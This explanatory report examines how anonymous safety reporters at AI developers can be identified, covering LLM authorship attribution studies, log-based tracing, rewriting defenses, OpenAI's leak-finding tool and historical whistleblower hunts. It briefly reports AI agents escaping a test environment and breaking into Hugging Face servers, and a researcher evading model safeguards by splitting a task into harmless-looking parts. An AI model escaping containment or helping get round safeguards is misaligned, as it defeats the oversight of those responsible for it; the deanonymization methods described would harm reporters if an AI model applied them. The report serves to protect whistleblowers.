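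A company can forbid its staff to look for an anonymous reporter. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used its Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version does not contain that sentence, though it promises to respect requests for anonymity and prohibits retaliation. The older wording was stronger against a deliberate search, but neither version can stop a manager from recognizing the facts in a report.

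Formal privacy guarantees have a similar limit. Richter and Kusner propose choosing audits partly at random, but this cannot remove a suspicion the employer already had.

In the invented example, there is a 50% chance that Robin did not send the report. If Robin didn't, Robin may suffer for having spoken openly, while the real reporter, whose estimated probability of being the sender is 3.6%, attracts little attention. Colleagues who see this may keep quiet in the next meeting.

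The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with anonymous and de-identified voluntary PIDs* (2026), a guideline for public agencies in New South Wales, treats wrongful suspicion as a risk to manage from the start. Agencies should not try to find out who sent an anonymous report, but they should check whether anyone had complained about the problem before, whether the contents point to a known person, and whether anyone is in danger because others wrongly think they sent it. The Ombudsman also wants reporters to consider, before choosing anonymity, that a colleague might be blamed. According to the Queensland Ombudsman's *Public interest disclosure case studies*, an investigation to identify an anonymous reporter could itself amount to a reprisal.

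Australian corporate law also protects people who are wrongly suspected of reporting. ASIC explains that nobody may harm a person for being believed or suspected to have made a protected disclosure, or to be able to make one, so Robin could have a claim without having sent anything. ASIC recommends that companies assess the danger to other staff who might come under suspicion, and keep records of their assessments. To do this, a compliance officer has to ask the same questions as someone trying to identify the reporter. The resulting record could amount to a ranked list of suspects, and the officer would have to keep it from Robin's managers as carefully as a reporter's name.

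## How writing style identifies an author

Even if a whole team knew the facts in a report, the way it is written may point to one person. For example, an engineer might often start sentences with "So" or cite the same paper whenever evaluations come up. Inferring who wrote a text from its style and content is called authorship attribution. An employer could combine this inference with what it knows about who had access to the facts.

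### From counting words to asking a language model

Early methods relied on common words that writers choose without much thought. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of the Federalist Papers, a series of essays on the American constitution signed "Publius". Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Hamilton used "upon" much more often than Madison. Mosteller and Wallace concluded from many such differences that Madison very probably wrote the disputed essays.

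A method from 2002, Burrows' Delta, turns differences like these into a distance. An analyst measures how often each of perhaps 150 common words appears in the anonymous text and in writing samples from each candidate. For each word, the analyst subtracts the average frequency across all the texts and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the frequencies vary. This gives a score z. Delta is the average difference between two writers' scores over n words:

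Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(report) − zᵢ(candidate)|

Suppose "which" makes up 0.5% of the words a team writes, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. In an anonymous report it makes up 0.7%, two standard deviations above the team's average, so the report's score is 2. A colleague who uses the word 0.65% of the time scores 1.5, a difference of 0.5 from the report. Another, who uses it 0.4% of the time, scores −1, a difference of 3. The candidate with the smallest average difference over all the words is the most likely author. The method needs writing samples from every candidate, which an employer has in its email archive, and a text long enough to give reliable frequencies.

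Content can identify an author too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 study in which Hill and Provost identified who wrote an academic paper 40–45% of the time from its citations alone.

Large language models have made attribution much easier. They learn from huge amounts of public text, including much of what researchers have published, so an investigator can ask a model who wrote a text. Models have become much better since 2023 at identifying both who wrote a text and whom it describes. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested the second task in *Anonymity at Risk?* by asking models to name the people in 7,673 anonymized Swiss court rulings. The models identified one person, and the researchers said that "for now" the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases.

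### A test on 15,136 peer reviews

Desai and colleagues tested newer models on peer reviews, in which researchers anonymously assess each other's papers. They used 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorized who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had helped run the conference, did these experiments alone so that nobody else on the team saw the reviews.

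Each model was given the text of one review and asked to name its author. It had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, was right for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Someone picking at random from the 3,342 reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time. Names with abbreviated first names or missing middle names counted as correct; with exact matching, Fable 5.2's result was 50.2%.

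The models also had to explain their answers. For a signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view about economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The combination fits very few people, even though each clue alone fits many. A model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer, but on the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and less often when it cited the review's format.

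An investigator could also act only on confident answers. Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall on the study's public texts, which included stories, papers and Reddit comments. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

### From a list of reviewers to a list of staff

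Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 a sample of 2,000 reviews and ICML's published list of 3,672 of its 2020 reviewers, and asked it to choose each review's author from the list. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84.1%. The model was therefore right for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

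An AI developer's staff list is similar. It may include a few thousand people, many of whom publish machine-learning research. The employer can also narrow it to those who knew the facts in the report.

But Desai and colleagues did not test workplace reports, so 76% is not an estimate of an employer's chance of success. Many engineers and security staff have published little or nothing. A safety report may be shorter than a review, and its author has more reason to disguise their style. The ICML reviews also date from before most people wrote with AI assistance. However, an employer has private writing samples that the researchers did not give the models, such as years of messages and design documents.

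Writing samples can be powerful evidence of who wrote a text when there are few candidates. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between software developers and AI coding tools. The researchers treated the older conversations as known samples and the most recent quarter as anonymous. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, and matched each anonymous conversation to the most similar known one. With about 30 known developers, they correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of them, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of developers outside the known group. The researchers had removed usernames, file paths and project names, but developers who kept working on the same problem were probably still easier to match.

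Even an unreliable attribution can change whom an employer suspects. In the invented example of fifteen people, Robin had already raised the concern in a meeting and had a 50% chance of being the reporter, while each of the fourteen colleagues had a 3.6% chance. Suppose a model picks the right author from the fifteen 55% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other fourteen, at about 3.2% each. If it names Sam, one of the quiet colleagues, that answer is 17 times as probable if Sam wrote the report as it is if someone else did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Sam is the reporter becomes:

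17 / (17 + 14 + 13) = 39%

The 14 is Robin's weight and the 13 is the remaining colleagues'. Sam is now the main suspect, ahead of Robin, whose probability is 32%. If the model names Robin instead, Robin's probability rises from 50% to 94%. That figure is too high if the model named Robin because of an opinion that Robin had also expressed in the meeting, since the investigator would then count the same evidence twice.

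Picking from a list of names can also produce false accusations. For about 16% of the 2,000 ICML reviews, the true author was not on the list, so any name the model chose from it was wrong. An employer that leaves contractors off its list, or assumes that only one team could have known, would create the same problem. The person the model names might be a colleague who has published more.

Someone could even imitate a colleague on purpose. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two Reddit comments in the style of each of several hundred users, giving it only the username and the forum. Opus 5.5 later saw the imitations without a name. It attributed at least one to the intended user for 74 of the 166 users whom it said it knew and had identified from their real comments. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people, but the result is a good reason not to treat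 a stylistic match as proof.

Models would rarely refuse to help an investigator. Even the two that refused most often, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so for under 2% of the texts that the researchers sent through programming interfaces. The software around a model can greatly affect how often it answers. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, but for only 14 through the programming interface. A company that builds its own models can decide what they refuse to do for its investigators.

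### Who is harder to name

The models were best at identifying people whose public writing they had probably seen in training. Desai and colleagues gave each model a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. For ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the author 76% of the time when it had rated that person 3, and never when it had rated them 0. A senior researcher with many papers and an active blog is therefore much easier to identify than a recent graduate who has published nothing.

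This protection may shrink as models improve. On a sample of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 8% of the users it had a little information about when it used low reasoning effort, meaning little step-by-step work before answering. At maximum effort, it named 38%. Accuracy for users it had no information about rose from zero to about 8%. A public model's lack of information about a researcher also gives no protection against an employer that supplies its own writing samples.

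Short texts were harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. The researchers also tested it on 398 private reviews from six people. It identified the author of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter summaries of other people's reviews. A shorter report therefore reveals less about who wrote it, but it also gives the people handling it less information.

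### When the content identifies the author

Researchers often cite their own papers, and someone writing a safety report might do so without thinking. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those cases, compared with 17% of the others. A reference to the writer's own internal memo could be just as revealing.

Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who worked on the problem in each of 34 recent papers about language and computing. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who had written the paper, it was right 76% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between 12% and 53% suggests that the way an author frames a problem reveals far more about their identity than the general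 subject does.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found the same kind of clue in a setting closer to a small team. They gave models a paper's title and abstract and a list of five experts in its field. The models narrowed down the likely authors better than people did, even when the researchers excluded clues from style and citations. A colleague who always describes safety problems in terms of incentives, for example, may be recognizable however they word a report.

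Models can also search the web to identify an author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarize each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), gave 25 wrong names, and mostly declined to guess for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers expect most pseudonymous users to be harder to find, because people who publicly link their accounts are not trying to hide.

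In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to find people's Hacker News accounts from their LinkedIn profiles. One model extracted personal details from the posts, and a search found the accounts with the most similar details. Other models compared the best candidates and estimated their confidence in the match. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the proposed matches were right, the method found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates. It still found 55% among 89,000, so the much larger pool gave only modest protection.

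The amount a person revealed mattered more. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link people's comments about films in different Reddit communities, they succeeded for 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Their method relied mainly on what people said and only slightly on writing style, so changing the style of a text would do little against it.

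Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on the interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in December 2025. Li had already traced six of these interviews to published work, getting past the models' safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues did not need to divide the job this way. Their agent attempted 33 of the 125 interviews and named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct. They had to check the matches by hand, without confirmed identities to compare them against, so neither success rate is certain.

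Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the interviews came out and suggested withdrawing them and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described its removal of some details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had clarified the dataset's description but left the interviews online.

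An operator that deletes names from a safety report before passing it on gives the reporter similarly weak protection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool for removing personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset.

### Rewriting a report to hide its author

The obvious defense is to have an AI model rewrite the report. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text in their study twice, to make its author harder to identify without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives the percentage of authors they named correctly, averaged over the two versions.

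| Type of text | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
| Published peer reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Rewriting helped most with the private reviews, where it prevented more than half of the correct identifications. It helped little with research papers, probably because their ideas identify the authors regardless of wording. The ideas in a detailed safety report may identify its author in the same way. Rewriting also gave well-known writers little protection. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model identified 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterward. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2, their strongest model, on the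 rewritten texts, so the remaining risk could be higher than the table suggests.

Rewriting may hide an author better when it targets that person's habits. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small language model describe a writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite the writer's texts to suppress those habits. They tested the rewritten texts on a program trained to tell ten bloggers apart. The program's F1, a score out of 100 that drops when it names the wrong author or misses the right one, fell from 66 to 26, compared with 37 after ordinary paraphrasing. For nine online reviewers, it fell from 77 to 21, compared with 29 after paraphrasing.

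An attacker who knows about the defense can recover some of the lost accuracy. When Khan and colleagues retrained their program on rewritten reviews, its score rose from 21 to 35. The defense can also change the meaning of the text. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the rewritten versions scored about 0.7. In a safety report, a small change could turn a measured result into a suspicion or remove the condition under which a model failed, so a reporter has to check every sentence of the rewritten version against the original.

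Having an AI model draft the whole report from notes might hide more of the writer's style. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the 770 published peer reviews that a detection program classed as AI-generated, compared with 45% of those it classed as human. However, the study did not test AI drafting as a defense, and the reviewers who relied on AI may have differed in other ways, such as having published less. An AI draft would also still contain the facts in the notes.

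### The risk of using a company's AI tool

A reporter who pastes a draft into an AI tool to disguise it may create a new record of who wrote it. An employer that monitors the tool could find the original text, the request to disguise it and the account that sent them. It could then easily match the finished report to the draft. Desai and colleagues saw a related problem in an early test, when Claude Code quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text the owner had written. They kept account details from the models in nearly all of their later attribution tests.

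A personal AI account keeps the draft out of the employer's systems unless the employer is the AI provider. The provider receives the draft in either case. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying of sensitive ChatGPT conversations that "we could be required to produce that" in a lawsuit.

Some services forward requests to AI providers without the user's name or network address. The provider can still read the text, and Pham and colleagues showed that it could compare the text with the same user's earlier, identified conversations. They tried two tools that rewrite requests to hide who wrote them, but neither changed the number of users they could identify by much.

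Reporters can avoid sending a draft to anyone by using a model that runs entirely on their own computer. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes an offline model that rewrites a text in the voice of a randomly chosen character. The main model that Khan and colleagues used has about three billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, and is small enough to run on many ordinary laptops. But the laptop should not belong to the employer, whose security software may record the draft before the model rewrites it.

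## What company logs and leak investigations reveal

Even if a report contains only widely known facts in a disguised style, the reporter may have left traces on the employer's computers, many of them before making the report. A careful researcher will reread the evaluation, save a copy of the important page and look up how the hotline works, and a company laptop may record every step. Companies already keep such records for purposes such as fixing faults and catching intruders, so an investigator may only have to search them.

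### The traces a report leaves

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Document access | Who opened a file, when, and often which version |
| Downloads and printing | Who copied a file or printed it, as in the case of Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor |
| Browser and network | Who visited the hotline's website from a company laptop or over the office Wi-Fi |
| Managed phones | Which apps are on a phone that the company administers, and sometimes where the phone has been |
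| Chat and email | Who complained about the problem or asked how to report it, sometimes including messages they later deleted |
| Badges and cameras | Who was in the building, and near which room |
| File metadata | Who created or last edited an attachment, and on what device |
| Internal AI tools | What each employee asked, and when |

Encryption between a browser and the hotline's website keeps anyone watching the network from reading what the reporter types, but it usually doesn't hide which site the reporter visited. Monitoring software on the reporter's laptop may record both.

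### How logs combine

Any one of these logs may match dozens or hundreds of people, but very few may appear in two or three of them. In the invented example, 40 of the developer's 3,000 staff had access to the evaluation. Suppose all 40 opened it, 3% of staff visited the hotline's website in the month before the report, and 20% were connected to the company network when it arrived. If the reporter is one of the 40 and the logs are independent of each other, the expected number of other people who match is:

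39 × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of staff who appear in the second and third logs. The chance that at least one other person matches is 1 − (1 − p₁p₂)³⁹.

| Logs combined | Other people expected to match | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the evaluation | 39 | 100% |
| Also visited the hotline's website | 1.2 | 70% |
| Also connected when the report arrived | 0.2 | 21% |

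If the reporter appears in all three logs, there is a 79% chance that nobody else does, which would leave the investigator with a single name.

Real logs are rarely independent, since people on the same project share working hours and worries. If a quarter of the team looked up the hotline after a tense meeting, about two people besides the reporter would match all three logs. A more dangerous mistake is to identify the wrong person. If the reporter visited the hotline's website from a home computer, there is still a 70% chance that at least one colleague appears in the first two logs. That colleague may have wanted to report expenses fraud, but would appear to have made the safety report.

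Access logs weaken the protection that comes from sharing documents widely. If 400 people could open an evaluation but only 40 did, an investigator can use the log to narrow the search to those 40.

### Why AI developers monitor staff

AI developers have good reasons to keep these logs. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and research secrets are valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Employees already have legitimate access to some of this material, so defenses against outsiders don't stop them from taking it. For this reason, security frameworks call for insider-threat programs, as does the catalog of controls published by the American standards agency NIST. These programs typically collect logs, use them to establish what is normal for each employee, and alert security staff to unusual behavior.

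Staff have made some of the strongest demands for tighter security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, based on five people's accounts, that employees began warning OpenAI's leaders and board before late 2022. Most of the company's code was in one repository, and employees were concerned that anyone with access to it could see the details of many unrelated projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

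In company logs, a researcher gathering evidence for a safety report can look like someone stealing data. Both may open and copy old files unrelated to their current work late at night. An alert doesn't show the person's motive, so someone has to investigate and may find a report the researcher hasn't sent yet.

### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The charge is an allegation and he is presumed innocent, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden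 Recording Device* (2026) notes.

Investigators learned little from the device itself because nobody could recover or decrypt the files on its memory card. The case relies largely on other records, which Gioino (2026) describes from court papers in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere recorded Alfozan near it on ten days in September, including 28 September, the day someone compiled the device's software. Someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom prosecutors have not charged, to get instructions for building a recorder. Investigators connected that account to his own through shared identifiers and network addresses. About six weeks before the device was installed, Alfozan had allegedly asked OpenAI's internal AI agent about meeting rooms and where outside partners usually met.

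After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Security staff also searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board. In November, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported further allegations that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

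The FBI can obtain records that an employer can't, so a company looking for a safety reporter would have less evidence. But OpenAI owned the office cameras and the internal AI agent. A reporter who asks such an agent how anonymous the hotline is may create a similar record, and using a relative's account does not reliably hide who asked.

OpenAI said in October that its models helped trace the recorder to an employee. The company has not made clear which records the models searched, or whether they identified Alfozan or only supported a suspicion already raised by camera footage. It is also unclear whether OpenAI noticed his questions to the internal agent before it found the device. Fortune asked, but OpenAI had not replied when Gioino's article appeared.

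### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the tool the text of a news article about the company. The tool can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds files or conversations that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

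This automates working out which facts in a text are secret and who could have known them, which would take a human investigator much longer. The same method would work on an anonymous safety report, although there is no public evidence that OpenAI has used it on one. People with access are only possible sources, so the security team would still need other evidence to choose between them.

The Information relied on one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. OpenAI has not said publicly who may use it, whether anyone must approve a search, or whether it can read reports made to the Integrity Line.

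### The 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the week of 28 September 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 1 October, and the three published a letter on 8 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's public reply of 9 October, which confirmed that the firings happened "last week".

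The case of these three is relevant to how OpenAI polices contact with outside evaluators, although none of them was an anonymous reporter. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

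OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), also referred to policies on "accessing" such information. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 9 October statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

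The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different reason for being dismissed:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that "talking to METR was my job".
- Wang says the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she says, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.
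- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. The letter adds that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The three also deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model.

An access log would show that Wang's account opened the email, but not whether she meant to open it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, 2026) says she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes. The article is an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge either version of events.

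The dispute leaves other researchers unsure how much they may tell an evaluator. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he spoke to METR, even someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can't safely assume they may speak frankly. That person also has almost no anonymity, because if METR raised a problem that only its contact at OpenAI could have described, the company would know whom to suspect.

In the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers warn that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The researchers are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published data on how many colleagues now stay silent. But staff need only believe that the researchers' account might be true to be deterred from speaking.

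OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In 2024 The Information reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on one. According to the commentary *openai 8 the right to warn*, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a memo he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of a separate memo about security. If he is right, a company can go back to an employee's old exchange with outsiders after that employee raises a concern.

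### Keeping leak investigators away from reports

A developer can protect its model weights without letting its security team search freely for researchers who report safety concerns anonymously. Four safeguards would help, though each has a weakness.

A company can exclude its reporting channel from monitoring. It would have to stop logging visits to the hotline's website in every system, including the network, the browser and the laptop's security software, and block internal search and AI tools from accessing reports. A thief could try to send secrets through the unmonitored channel, but limiting the size of attachments would at least stop anyone from sending a large model's weights. Alternatively, the company could have every laptop load the hotline's page automatically each day. In the invented example, this would raise the share of staff in the second log from 3% to 100%, so that log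 would no longer narrow the list.

Separating security staff from those who handle reports keeps the text of a report away from people who can search the logs. Senator Schatz's office asked OpenAI in a letter whom its whistleblower channels report to. OpenAI's Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, but its Security team may lead misconduct investigations, so the company does not fully separate the two jobs. Complete separation is difficult when a report concerns a security flaw, because the security team may be the only people able to fix it, though they don't need the original report to do so.

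A rule that security staff need independent approval before a search could stop them from treating a safety report as a leak. Someone outside the security team, such as a lawyer who answers to the board, would ask what theft or other offense the team suspected and whether the search might expose someone who had reported a safety concern. An attempt to steal model weights may leave no time for this, so the rule would need an emergency exception with a prompt review afterward. The approver must also be able to refuse without risking their job.

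Finally, the company can log every search its investigators make, recording who searched, what they looked for and why. The security team must not be able to edit this log, and someone independent must read it. Logging makes an improper search harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one, and could give an employee evidence of retaliation. The log would also contain the names of suspected reporters, so the company would have to restrict access to it.

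No major AI developer is publicly known to have committed to all four safeguards. OpenAI's assurance about the Integrity Line's metadata comes closest to the first, but doesn't cover the company's laptops, network or internal AI tools. In 2024, OpenAI banned seeking out a reporter's identity, but the ban did not require searches to be approved or recorded. By January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policies and had publicly promised none of these safeguards.

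## Cases in which an anonymous reporter was hunted or exposed

No AI developer is publicly known to have searched for the author of an anonymous safety report. Other organizations have done so, and official documents describe a few of these searches in detail.

### Barclays

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received two anonymous letters about a senior executive it had hired. The first was signed "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the sender made personal allegations about the executive and questioned how the bank had hired him and how its chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with the allegations at a previous employer. The second letter, purportedly from a group of Barclays employees, made similar points.

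Staley had initiated the hiring and was himself a subject of the complaint. He believed some of the old allegations were true but thought a former colleague outside the bank had sent the first letter out of malice. On 28 June he asked Group Security, the team that investigates threats to the bank, to find out who wrote it. The next day senior colleagues, including some from Compliance, advised him against this, and Group Security stopped.

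The search resumed after a phone call on 8 July. Compliance told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated, and he assumed without checking that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later, without informing Compliance, he told Group Security that he had clearance to continue.

Barclays' Group Security had the envelope, its only clue to the letter's author, sent to an employee in the United States, whose contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. BloombergQuint's *Barclays Staff Said to Face U.S. Whistle-Blower Interviews* (2017) reports that the bank's head of information security had sought help from the U.S. Postal Inspection Service, a law enforcement agency. Group Security then tried and failed to get video of the postage purchase, and on 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the author. The author had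 avoided the bank's computers by using the mail, but video of the purchase might still have identified them.

Staley didn't order a search for the author of the second letter, because the bank's whistleblowing policy protected employees. But he thought the same people had probably written both letters, so finding the author of the first could have exposed the author of the second, as the FCA pointed out. An employee who poses as a shareholder widens the pool of possible authors, but may lose the protection of a policy that covers only staff. Barclays' whistleblowing team avoided this problem by treating internal and external reports alike, partly because it often couldn't tell them apart.

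The bank's board learned of the search in early 2017 and reported it to the regulators. In May 2018 the FCA fined Staley £321,200, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him another £321,230 (*Final Notice*, 2018). Together the fines were about 14% of the £4.6 million annual income the FCA used in its calculation. He kept his job, though WealthBriefing reports that Barclays took back £500,000 of his bonus.

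The FCA penalized Staley for breaking a conduct rule that requires people who work at regulated financial firms to act with "due skill, care and diligence". That rule would not apply to the head of an AI developer.

In December 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays and its New York branch $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). The department did not fine Staley. In the settlement, quoted by WealthBriefing, the department credited the bank with building a suitable whistleblowing program but found that "a few influential members of the bank's top echelon" had not accepted how much anonymity mattered.

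### West Suffolk Hospital

The search at West Suffolk Hospital in England most closely resembles a hunt within a small research team. The suspects were mostly specialists who worked together, knew about the same incident and had argued about it with their managers.

*West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021), an independent inquiry, describes an anesthetist, Dr A, who injected himself with medication for back pain in November 2017 while responsible for an unconscious patient. When the incident became known in March 2018, managers let him continue working without restrictions, and several senior colleagues objected openly. In July 2018, staff connected the wrong fluid to another patient's arterial line during surgery at which Dr A was the anesthetist. She died about five weeks later.

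In October 2018 her widower received a typed letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff". It blamed Dr A for the fluid error, described the earlier injection and alleged "a big cover up". The letter was partly wrong, since Dr A had not caused the error and the hospital was already investigating it. Everyone Outram interviewed thought writing to a grieving family in this way was unacceptable.

The trust, the public body that runs the hospital, had to investigate a possible data breach because whoever wrote the letter knew the patient's home address. Its executives also believed the letter was a malicious attack on colleagues. They tried to find out who had written it, and Outram found no evidence that they considered why a staff member might have felt unable to raise the matter internally.

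They began with the computer records, which showed that staff had opened the patient's electronic files more than 26,000 times in about three months and that 201 people had opened the section containing her address. The trust cut this list to 131, by criteria that nobody could explain to Outram, and asked each person why they had looked. Nearly all had been involved in her care. The trust then cut the list to seven, mainly by picking people it believed had known about Dr A's injection, but nearly everyone in anesthetics and the operating theaters had heard about it.

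One person Outram interviewed compared the search to looking for "a needle in a bunch of needles". The first list may not have included the author, because the patient's address also appeared on paper records and sticky labels, and the operating theaters had computers with a shared login.

Four of the seven suspects had openly raised concerns about Dr A, like Robin in the invented example, who became the main suspect for speaking in a meeting. But Outram thinks one of the four, Dr C, was unlikely to write anonymously because she had been willing to complain under her own name to the chief executive, the chair and other board members. Two board members were also responding well to her when the letter was sent, so she had little reason to go outside the hospital.

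This disagreement greatly affects the calculation. The example put the probability that Robin was the reporter at 50% because it treated the remark as strong evidence against Robin. If the remark is instead half as likely when Robin is the reporter as when a given colleague is, that probability falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 14), or 3.4%.

The police had found fingerprints on the envelope but decided against a criminal investigation. In spring 2019 the trust asked the suspects for fingerprints and handwriting samples. Only one agreed to give fingerprints, which did not match. The trust warned those who refused that failing to give a good reason "could be evidence which implicates you". Two of the suspects could not have posted the letter themselves, because one was abroad that day and the other was in bed after surgery. The trust kept them under investigation until August.

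Only the handwriting evidence led to an accusation. In January 2019, before the trust had asked anyone for a sample, its director of workforce sent an expert an envelope with two handwritten words on it, from a petition that Dr C had started. The trust later sent samples from five people, and the expert concluded that Dr C was "more likely than not" to have addressed the anonymous envelope. This was the fourth of five levels on the expert's scale, one above inconclusive. Nobody had told the expert how many other people had opened the patient's records.

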